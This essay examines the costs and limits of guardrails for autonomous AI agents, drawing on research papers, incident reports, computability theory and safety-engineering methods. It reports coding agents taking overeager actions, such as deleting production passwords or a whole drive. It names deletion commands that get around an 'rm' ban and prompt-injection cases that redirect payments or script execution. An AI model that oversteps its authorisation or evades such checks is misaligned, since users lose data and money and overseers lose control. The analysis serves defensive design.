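# The cost of specifying guardrails for autonomous AI agents

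## What a guardrail for an AI agent is and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. The tools are programs such as a file editor, a web browser, a payment service or a command line. People can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent that picks a bad action may delete a file or send an email before anyone looks. People who deploy agents therefore use guardrails, which are limits or checks outside the agent's choice that can stop, alter or contain its actions. Examples are a written rule, a second model that screens requests, a person who must approve actions, and a sealed-off copy of the machine where mistakes do little damage.

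Guardrails take money and time, and they reduce how much work the agent finishes. Many also require someone to specify what the agent may do before knowing what it will encounter. Can people anticipate an agent's failure modes (the distinct ways it can cause harm or miss its purpose) well enough to write limits against them? And when do the losses from those limits outweigh the harm they prevent?

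### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a cycle of five steps. The model receives a request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is one request by the agent to act, such as by running a command. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and that response is the final answer. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Larger jobs take longer, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents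 misuse files, reports that a session can take up to hundreds of iterations.

The model in this cycle only produces text. A separate program, the harness, carries out the calls the model requests, so other code can read each request and refuse it before the harness acts on it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the equivalent documentation from the maker of ChatGPT, also describes checks at other points. They can cover the user's request, the final output, and the arguments and results of individual tool calls, and the agent can also pause for a person to decide. In a chain of agents, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the last, which leaves a gap in between. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. An input check can also run in parallel with the agent, which saves time but lets the agent start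 work that the check may then reject.

A check on a tool call usually ends in a pass or a block. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a third verdict, corrective feedback, after which the agent may try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person. Even a plain block does not end the run. According to Anthropic, the model receives the rejection as the result of its call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A block may therefore have almost no effect on the task if the agent finds a harmless alternative, or it may push the agent onto a harmful route that no rule covers.

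What a guardrail can check also depends on where it sits. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a gateway between the harness and its tool servers receives each tool request in full detail but misses actions that take another path, while monitoring inside the operating system captures nearly every action but not the content that passes through. Developers can also set blunter limits that don't examine individual actions, by capping the number of turns or the money that a run spends. Anthropic's kit sets neither cap by default.

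### An agent asked to free disk space

Suppose a woman whose laptop is nearly full types "free up some disk space" to an agent with command-line access. The disk holds a large browser cache, a 40-gigabyte virtual machine (a simulated computer stored as a file) from a job she finished last year, and her family photographs, which she has not backed up. She would be glad to lose the first two. She doesn't mention the photographs because it doesn't occur to her that anyone would delete them.

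Her policy states which actions the agent may and may not take. She could write it as a blocklist, which forbids the listed actions and permits everything else. Suppose its only entry forbids using `rm`, the usual deletion command, on the Photos folder. Or she could write an allowlist, which permits the listed actions and refuses everything else. Suppose it allows deletion only inside the browser's cache folder, and the operating system enforces this limit by folder, whichever command the agent uses.

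| What the agent tries | Would she mind? | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stored web images from the cache folder | No | Runs | Runs |
| Delete the old virtual machine | No | Runs | Refused (wrongful block) |
| Delete the photographs with `rm` | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the photographs with a short Python script | Yes | Runs (miss) | Refused |
| Delete unsent drafts that a mail program keeps in the cache folder | Yes | Runs (miss) | Runs (miss) |

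A wrongful block is a harmless action that a guardrail stops, and a miss is a harmful action that it lets through. Zhong and colleagues list real equivalents of the fourth row, including `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`, which all get around a ban on `rm`. Both lists fail in the last row because whoever wrote "cache folder" assumed that everything in it was disposable.

Security engineers have preferred allowlists for half a century. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, uses the older name *whitelist* for a list of programs and other entities authorised to run "according to a well-defined baseline". The preference goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a short summary of their principles, gives one of them as basing access on "permission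 rather than exclusion". Another is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because what a task needs depends on what the user asks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. A task-specific policy, produced for one request and then discarded, could allow only this. A fixed policy, written before deployment and applied to every task, would have to be looser because nobody could have known what this request needed before it arrived. The disk-space request is even harder to write a policy for because it names no file.

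If the agent deletes the photographs, it has taken an overeager action, meaning one that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an action as overeager when it falls outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads from a location that they had marked as sensitive beforehand. In a test similar to the photographs example, they gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of them rubbish and one the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four deleted the passwords. Over 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three of the products took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. A fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. These rates don't describe everyday work,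 because Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do worse than a careful one.

In the same study, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs on paired scenarios when the request had no written statement of scope, and in none when it had one. Such a statement is not a guardrail, because only the agent's own choice enforces it, and instructions of this kind fail in practice. Of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 56 involved an agent that did not follow its user's instructions. An agent can also do more than a specific request asks for. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* relays a developer's account of asking for a project's cache to be cleared and losing the contents of a whole drive.

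### Narrow and open-ended agents

How much of an agent's guardrails anyone can settle in advance depends heavily on the kind of agent. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) separate domain-specific, or narrow, agents from general-purpose, or open-ended, ones. A narrow agent has a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools for them, while an open-ended agent takes requests without a fixed scope and has broad tools such as a command line or control of the screen. For example, an airline's booking agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds, but cannot reach the internet or run code, is narrow. Its owner can write "if the passenger has already flown part of the trip, do not cancel it" and expect the rule to hold for every customer.

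Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent safety and security, looking for rules that were precise enough to check against a record of what the agent did and that held across tasks. They found such rules in five of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents and in none of the 55 for open-ended ones. Benchmarks contain only the rules researchers chose to write down, and a company may well have others. Still, this split is what one would expect if rules can be listed when the agent's job is bounded. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents had no such rules, so being able to list the rules does not mean that anyone has done it.

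The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to whether it is narrow or open-ended. A command line is a single tool, but an agent can use it to do nearly anything the user can, which is why the disk-space agent is open-ended. Its developer could rebuild it as a narrow agent with two tools, one that reports the size of each folder and one that empties the browser cache. That version could not alter or delete the photographs, but it also could not remove the virtual machine, so the woman would have to find and delete those 40 gigabytes herself. Like other guardrails, narrowing an agent also stops it from doing some jobs that people want done.

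### Six costs

Limiting an agent has six costs: finding and writing the rules, maintaining them, running the checks, interrupting people, losing tasks that are wrongly blocked, and the harm that guardrails fail to prevent.

Typing a rule to protect the Photos folder takes a minute. Realizing that the photographs and the drafts in the cache folder need protection takes longer, and somebody then has to test that the rule works. Vendors of general coding agents have put real effort into such rules. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules that six of these products apply to shell commands and found about 150 in Claude Code, 120 in Codex CLI (with 4,700 lines of code), 122 in VS Code's Copilot (with 5,600 lines) and none in Cursor. Those rules match the text of a command, not its effect on the files, so even the longest list leaves openings like the Python script in the table.

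Rules also go out of date. If the woman's photo program moves its library to a new folder after an update, a rule about the old folder no longer protects the library, and she will get no error message. The specification cost is the labour of finding, writing, testing and maintaining a policy.

Running the checks takes little time or money by comparison, at least where it has been measured. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which governs software-development agents with checks in ordinary code, reports 33.3 milliseconds of added time per task, or 1.1% of a typical three-second call to a model. Checks that themselves use a model are slower. *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 600 milliseconds to inspect each tool call. On AgentDojo, a common test set for agents, it inspected 4.22 calls per task, which accounted for 7.24% of total task time. *AgentGuard* (2026), which gives a coding agent extra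 verification steps, raised the average cost of a run from $0.158 to $0.162 and made it take 3.9% longer. Each system's developers reported these figures for tasks they chose themselves. Even if the true figures were several times higher, computing time would rarely determine whether a guardrail is worth having.

People's time is more expensive. When a check requires a person's decision, the agent has to wait and the person has to interrupt other work. People who see too many approval prompts also stop reading them.

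When an agent is doing harmless work, wrongful blocks can be a guardrail's largest drawback. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks. With one guardrail that wrongly flagged 26.76% of harmless cases, it completed 45.15%. When the same guardrail also received a camera image, its false alarms fell to 18.12% and completion rose to 50.67%. Across the guardrails tested, completion was closely tied to the rate of false alarms. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which studies defences for agents' stored memories, measures the two separately. A false alarm doesn't always reduce completion, since it may discard a memory the agent didn't need. Similarly, the woman loses 40 gigabytes if the guardrail wrongly blocks the agent on the virtual machine,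 but nothing if it does so on an empty folder.

*Parallax* (2026), a proposal for a safer agent architecture, calls the false positive rate the most consequential measure in practice because users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake turn the protection off, as many did with overzealous antivirus software. A stricter policy can therefore lead to more harm than a looser one that users leave on.

The last item is residual loss, the expected harm that remains with the guardrail in place. It is the sum, over everything that can still go wrong, of each harm's probability times its severity. Some of it comes from actions that bypass the check, and some from enforcing rules that were themselves wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended. Severity depends a good deal on whether anyone can reverse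 the harm. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved loss that was at least partly permanent, and 31% were easy to repair. The permanent share among all mishaps is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about serious mishaps than minor ones.

### Why foresight and price are separate questions

The two opening questions are separate, because rules for an open-ended agent can be worth writing even if nobody can foresee everything it might do. In the disk-space case, the woman cannot list every harmful thing that an agent with a command line could do to her laptop, but she can make one folder read-only. This takes a minute, blocks almost nothing she wants done, and prevents the worst loss on the disk.

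A guardrail can also be practical to specify but not worth the time. Suppose the same agent runs on a test machine that its owner wipes and rebuilds every night. The machine holds a few dozen known folders, and an engineer could write down in a week exactly which deletions are acceptable. But the worst the agent can do there is make someone rebuild the machine, so the engineer's week is better spent on other work.

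Most real rules lie somewhere between these cases, and the person who writes them can often choose how precise to make them. Hong and colleagues discuss an instruction for an airline agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Ordinary code cannot judge what counts as asking. A developer could substitute a cruder rule that locks the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule without fail, but it would also turn away a customer who asks for "some money back for the delay". Hong and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between the cost of implementation and the risk that remains. The trade-off should also account for customers who are wrongly refused because of their wording.

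## Why an open-ended agent's permitted actions cannot all be listed in advance

An open-ended agent has so many possible actions that listing the permitted ones can look hopeless. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a new policy for every request. The paper uses a test set called Toolathlon, whose 32 applications offer an agent more than 600 tools. With 600 tools, an agent could make 600¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁷, different sequences of ten calls, even before counting the different recipients, amounts and file names it could put into each call.

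Rules can cover whole classes of actions. A ban on a single tool takes one line to write and excludes about 10²⁶ of the possible sequences of ten calls. An allowlist of two tools leaves only 1,024 such sequences, and nobody has to review any of them. Laws against theft likewise don't list everything a person could steal. The size of the action space therefore doesn't show by itself that guardrails can't be written in advance. That depends on whether someone can write a rule beforehand that separates the acceptable actions from the rest.

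### The same action under two requests

Tiffany and colleagues compare two requests to an assistant that can read email and move money. The agent has to call its `send_money` tool if the user types "refund the person who sent me money last week", but the same call is theft if the user types "summarize my inbox". The theft might happen because one of the emails contains a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to redirect an agent that reads it. A fixed policy must either permit `send_money`, which leaves the user open to theft during the inbox summary, or forbid it, which blocks the refund. Inspecting the call more closely wouldn't help, because the two calls could be identical, including the recipient and the amount.

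A more refined rule can reduce both errors, but it tends to keep some of each. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper mostly by researchers at chip maker NVIDIA, discusses a fixed rule for `send_money` from an earlier defence called CaMeL. Roughly, the rule permits a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's own words and may see all the details of the transfer. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the legitimate payment because the payee's details are in the bill and not in the request. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, the rule permits the transfer because the user named Joe, but the agent may look up the price on the web, where an attacker's page can supply an inflated one. A further condition on the amount would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate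 requests whose price has to come from a web page.

Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem because it has a fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the developer of a phone app can choose permissions to suit the few things the app does, and that anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. A general assistant isn't limited to a few tasks in this way.

A fixed policy can have a separate clause for every kind of request when there are few kinds, as with an airline's booking agent. For an open-ended agent, the policy's author would have to foresee the requests as well as the actions, and something would have to match each freely worded request to the right clause. An author who writes the policy after the request arrives does not have to foresee the request, but still has to foresee what the task will involve.

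### Permissions that emerge during the task

In one AgentDojo task, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the channels she needs. According to the request, the details are in a message from Bob to Alice. Xiang and colleagues use this task to show how specific least privilege can be: the agent should read Alice's inbox, invite one person and add her to a few channels. The policy writer may not know the username or the channels until the agent opens Bob's message.

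A rule can solve part of this problem by referring to a value without stating it, for example by permitting an invitation only to the person whom Bob's message names. Tiffany and colleagues similarly let the agent send the refund only to a sender and in an amount that appear in the past week's transactions. The author of a policy can therefore leave out a name if they know where it will come from.

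Listing the permitted actions is harder when nobody knows what kind of action the task will need. If a user asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list at some web address, the agent must first fetch the page, but after that almost any tool could be appropriate. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar problem in debugging, where a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to fix it. A sensible initial policy lets the agent read the source code and run the tests. The agent then discovers that the crash happens only on the live system and that the evidence is in a log file elsewhere on the machine. It can't tell which other files it needs to read or change until it has read the log.

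Even routine jobs run into surprises of this sort. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has replaced the address the agent planned to call. A policy writer could add branches for a few likely errors, but the researchers think it is often infeasible to list all the relevant ones, especially in debugging, where each repair changes what fails next.

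It is less clear how often this happens. Xiang and colleagues cite a count in which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy partway through, and they treat the low number as a defect of the test set. They may well be right, since most AgentDojo tasks finish within five turns and take place in a synthetic environment. Still, the count gives some reason to think that a policy written at the start is adequate for many short tasks and becomes less adequate as tasks get longer.

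Users also change what they want. In Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example, the user then asks for a summary of the issue the agent has just commented on. The agent now needs different permissions, but its context (the text it is working from) may already include material a stranger wrote on the site. Clearing the context and writing a new policy is the secure option, but it discards whatever the agent has learned.

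### McCarthy's qualification problem

Even when the request is clear and all the relevant names are available, someone still has to state the conditions under which an action is appropriate. AI researchers found long ago that such conditions are very hard to list completely. John McCarthy, a founder of the field who wanted programs to reason from common-sense knowledge written in logic, called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks (the fittings that hold the oars) must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another.

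In a section called *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines giving someone the old puzzle about ferrying six people across a river in a boat that seats two. The person suggests walking to a bridge. When told he can't use a bridge, he suggests a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. Adding a sentence to the puzzle can exclude any one of these possibilities, but it won't exclude whatever he suggests next.

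McCarthy was writing about whether an action will succeed, but his point seems to extend naturally to whether it is permitted. An agent may delete the files in a cache folder provided that no running program needs them, no mail program keeps drafts there, the folder isn't a link to another folder, no court has ordered the owner to preserve her files, and so on. If anything, permission is the harder case, because its conditions include what other people own and expect.

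McCarthy claims that the number of qualifications would be "impractical and implausible", and his evidence is that people can always supply one more. This does not prove that the list is infinite. He also notes that puzzles avoid the problem by convention, since the solver may assume that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies. Someone who met the same six people on a real river bank could treat that assumption only as a hypothesis. A narrow agent's situation is a little like the puzzle, because its developer has decided which tools and records exist for it, while the situation of an agent with a command line is closer to the real river bank.

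McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A program may assume that the boat is usable unless the facts it has imply that something prevents this, and it withdraws the conclusion if it later receives information about a leak. People often reason this way, and it works well enough for planning. As a guardrail, the rule acts as a blocklist because it permits any action that no known fact counts against. If it wrongly permits an action on a folder, someone may lose her photographs, whereas a planner that is wrong about the boat has to make another plan.

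He also considered whether probabilities could replace the endless conditions, but thought they could not. People settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of a sea monster, so they have no probability to assign to it. Estimates of residual loss have the same weakness, because they omit any harm that nobody has thought of.

The frame problem is closely related to the qualification problem, but it concerns what stays true after an action rather than what must be true before it. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), McCarthy and Hayes first raised it as the problem of efficiently handling all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. A solver of the river puzzle, for example, has to assume that rowing across leaves the number of missionaries the same, although the puzzle never states this. A check on deletions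 involves both problems, since it has to establish that a file is safe to delete and that nothing else will stop working without it. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, treats the frame problem with the same kind of default.

Language models have a great deal of common sense that McCarthy's programs lacked, but *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how such models reason about actions, found errors that match both of these problems. Models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action had not touched, or overlooked an action's indirect effects. They also invented preconditions and judged a feasible action impossible. The best model in that study, DeepSeek-V3, is well behind current ones, so these errors are probably less common now. But even if a model handles most of the exceptions correctly, it is not a list of them, and nobody can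 inspect it in advance as they could a written policy.

### Limits that turn on meaning

Some limits are short and clear to a person, but ordinary code can't apply them. Tiffany and colleagues give the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice." Code can verify that the agent read the file and is sending one email, to Alice. But it can't tell whether the email is a faithful summary, so an email that left out an embarrassing figure in the notes would pass every check.

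*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for placing limits outside the model, concedes that formal policy languages cannot express "do not share sensitive data" or "do not take harmful actions", because what counts as sensitive or harmful depends on the context. Xiang and colleagues compare this with telling cats from dogs in photographs, which trained models do well although nobody has written a good rule for it in terms of pixels. Similarly, a person or a second model can judge whether a summary is faithful, with some errors, even though nobody can write the test down. Tiffany and colleagues, whose policies can call on a model for such judgements, therefore accept that generally no policy admits only appropriate sequences of actions.

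In other cases even a perfect judge would not know the answer. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, "urgent" might mean due within 24 hours or carrying a particular label, and only the user can say which. Xiang and colleagues also describe a developer who asks an agent to look into a bug report and propose a fix. The report contains a command that downloads and runs a script, supposedly to reproduce the bug. Running the script looks like part of the job, but it executes a stranger's code on the developer's machine. Human developers make this mistake too. Whether the step is acceptable depends on how much risk the organisation will take, and if nobody there has decided that, there is no correct policy yet to write down.

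### Tools that run any program

A guardrail can usually determine what a call to `send_money` will do, because the call contains the recipient and the amount. But a tool such as `run_python` takes a whole program as its argument, and Tiffany and colleagues note that tests on arguments cannot check whether such a program matches the user's intent. In their Toolathlon experiments, they denied every agent the main Python tool, which affected a handful of tasks that would have used it.

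Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. As Franco and Gershenson (2026) state the theorem in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, it applies to behaviour that depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function must get the same answer. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives staying within a refund limit as an example of such a behaviour.

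In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs before they run and must stop any that would open a safe. Someone submits a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle tested the program in runs of up to a million steps and found no reason to stop it.

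The general proof uses the same trick. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out and then opens the safe. This program is harmless exactly when the computation never ends, so a gatekeeper who judged every program correctly could tell whether any computation ends. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that, because one could always write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

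According to *The Two Boundaries* (2026), Rice's theorem applies to the control of agents only when the agent writes its programs in a language that can express any computation, such as Python, and the limit on the agent concerns what those programs do. If a developer replaces `run_python` with narrow tools, the first condition no longer holds for the check on each call. For example, the check can compare an amount with a refund limit without predicting what a program will do.

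The theorem also permits cautious checks that refuse some harmless programs. For example, a checker could accept only scripts that add up numbers and print the result. It would never accept a script that deletes a file, but it would also reject many useful scripts. A better checker would reject fewer, but Pérez-Acle proves that the number never falls to zero. Any rulebook n bits long that never admits a forbidden program also excludes some permissible program of about n bits. A finite blocklist has the opposite defect of always missing some dangerous programs because, as Franco and Gershenson observe, anyone can turn a dangerous program into infinitely many equivalents by adding parts that never run.

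Guardrails can sometimes work without predicting what a program will do. An operating system can refuse to delete a file in a read-only folder when a script attempts the deletion, without knowing beforehand whether the script would attempt it. Pérez-Acle shows that for prohibitions such as "never open the safe", watching a program catches every violation but can never prove that the program won't commit one later. If the rule is instead that every customer must eventually get an answer, watching can't establish a violation, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

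Real agents have finite memory and limited time, unlike the unlimited programs the theorem covers. With a time limit, a checker can always reach the right verdict, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs it needs about as long as running them for the whole period. Franco and Gershenson show that judging an agent's safety is PSPACE-complete when memory and time are limited. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of them.

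These results all concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, and rarely from typical ones. Agents don't write random programs, and an agent that is controlled by an attacker or looking for a way around a refusal may well write difficult ones. But for everyday scripts, Rice's theorem is probably a smaller obstacle than vague requests and permissions that the agent turns out to need halfway through a job.

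### What refusing by default changes

If nobody can list every harmful action, an obvious response is to use an allowlist. An allowlist will still omit actions that nobody thought of, and the agent may fail at its task because it can't take them, whereas under a blocklist those actions would be permitted and may do harm.

These unforeseen refusals can have mundane causes. In tests by Tiffany and colleagues, one policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". In another case, a check blocked an update to a rent "standing order" because the system stored it as a one-time payment. They add that a task can also fail when a tool breaks and the policy does not provide for the only workaround.

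Wrongly refusing an action is often better than wrongly allowing one. The agent can detect and report a refusal immediately, and a person can usually fix it by granting permission, whereas a photograph deleted by mistake may be unrecoverable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions preserves every earlier exclusion, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement works. An owner can therefore tighten a policy repeatedly without rechecking the old prohibitions, but loosening it may permit actions that were previously excluded.

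An allowlist still lets harm through if its entries are too broad, as with the unsent drafts in the cache folder, and one that includes `run_python` restricts very little. Refusing an action can also be dangerous. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers what happens when a cautious policy excludes possibilities that are needed for safety. For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers might be unable to shut out an intruder because its allowlist omits firewall changes.

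No policy written in advance for an open-ended agent, then, can be free of both misses and wrongful blocks. The case for this is stronger for some kinds of policy than for others. The refund example is enough to show it for policies that ignore the user's request, and there is a proof for policies that must judge arbitrary programs from their code. Where the difficulty lies in qualifications or the meaning of words, the evidence is long experience, shared by people who draft contracts, of rules that turned out to need another exception.

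A policy can trivially avoid misses by refusing everything, or wrongful blocks by permitting everything. It is more useful to rule out particular harms and accept some needless refusals in return. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse the rest, so it doesn't need a correct verdict on every program. For the woman with the full disk, the agent must delete the stored web images and keep the photographs, but it may delete or keep the old virtual machine. She could lock the Photos folder, let the agent delete the web images, and have it ask her about everything else.

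## How many failure modes can be found before deployment

The woman with the full disk can lock her Photos folder only if somebody thinks of the photographs before the agent starts. People who build aircraft and other risky systems also have to anticipate failures. They look for failure modes by reasoning through the design and by running the system many times to see what goes wrong.

### Reasoning through a calendar agent

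In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers write down how each part of a system could fail, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice in time. Many teams score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For an agent that manages someone's calendar, one entry might be that the calendar service returns an empty list, so the agent books a meeting over a doctor's appointment.

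FMEA is suited to analysing parts that break. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports the engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that most accidents in complex software instead begin with parts that work as designed but interact unsafely. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them.

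*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent's email to colleagues then discloses the appointment, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works correctly.

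Doshi and colleagues first list the stakeholders. They ask what each group values, and invert each value to get a loss. Next they look for agent behaviour that would lead to each loss, and decide which losses matter enough to act on. For those, they write a requirement in ordinary language and then a specification that a program can check.

| Step | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | Other people invited to the event |
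| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear about a change too late |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent puts private details in an email | The agent changes an event and doesn't tell them |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies every other attendee of a change |
| Specification | No email contains data that is private to people other than its recipient; an event's details are private to its attendees | One email to each attendee directly follows every change to an event |

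A program can check whether an email's recipient is on the guest list of the event that a detail came from, but it can't determine whether the detail is essential. Doshi and colleagues then sort the resulting rules into four lists: rules that forbid an action, rules that require one, rules that permit one without asking the user, and rules that leave the decision to the user.

A check on a single tool would probably miss this leak, because reading the calendar and telling Bob about a new time are each harmless. The harm comes from carrying the appointment's title from one tool to the other, and STPA leads the analyst to look for such combinations. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Three tools form six ordered pairs, while the 600 tools in Toolathlon form about 360,000. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to narrow agents because they think precise safety requirements for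 general ones are too hard to state.

Even for this small agent, the privacy rule is hard to get right. Under the rule, information is as private as whatever the agent derived it from. A strict reading makes even the new meeting time private, since the agent chose three o'clock after looking at private appointments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general problem that nobody can yet trace which inputs a model's output depends on. A cautious system therefore has to treat the output as being as private as everything the model has read, and before long it treats everything as private and blocks every email. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or asking the user to confirm.

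The method relies on people at nearly every step. Someone has to think of Bob as a stakeholder, decide how much his inconvenience matters, and label each piece of data as private or public. Doshi and colleagues want tool makers to supply the labels, but then the agent's owner has to trust the tool makers. An analysis can also stop too early. The paper mentions that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete an important event, but its two example requirements don't prevent either. An agent could delete the event, promptly notify everyone, and still meet both requirements.

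Tetteh and colleagues regard cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. The method requires an analyst to ask, for every action a controller can take, what would happen if the controller left it out, took it when it shouldn't, took it at the wrong moment, or stopped too soon or too late. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to answer these questions, and it listed 45 to 183 unsafe actions per system with models from five vendors. An engineer still has to review the output, because the models sometimes cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test.

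The length and quality of the list also depend on who or what draws it up. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, a pair of strong models found 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers were looking for, and a weaker pair found 15. The researchers could count the missing principles only because they had a list to compare against, which the developer of a new agent does not have.

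To test whether the calendar rules could work, Doshi and colleagues described the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic. Alloy's analyser then searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the guests. This shows that the rules are consistent and don't stop all useful work. The test didn't involve a language model or real calendars, and the analyser could only check for hazards that the researchers had already written down.

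### What clean test runs can establish

Testing can find failures that nobody thought of, but it takes many runs to show that a failure is rare. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If p were 3/n, this would be about e⁻³, or 5%. A tester who sees no failure in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

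With 300 clean runs, the tester can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a month would still fail about ten times a month. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the tester needs about 474,000 runs in all to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

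An average run cost $0.158 in the tests of *AgentGuard*, so 300,000 runs would cost about $47,000, which may be affordable. But somebody must check each run before it counts as clean, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute per run. If the checkers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The classic argument about these limits is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software such as flight controls, where engineers may want less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also considered workarounds, such as having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among their outputs. This helps a great deal if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do, to the accuracy required, again takes an impossible amount of testing.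 The same objection applies if a developer stacks two guardrails that each miss 1 attack in 1,000 and claims that together they miss 1 in a million.

Most agents don't need to be as reliable as aircraft systems. An owner who can accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000 test runs without a failure, which is reasonable to ask of a company selling a product. Testing falls short when the harms are rare and severe.

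*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more out of a small sample by estimating how likely each test request is to produce a given behaviour, even if it didn't do so when tried. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests, so the researchers can forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. This could save a lot of testing for behaviour that a developer already worries about, such as help with dangerous chemistry, but someone has to name the behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability.

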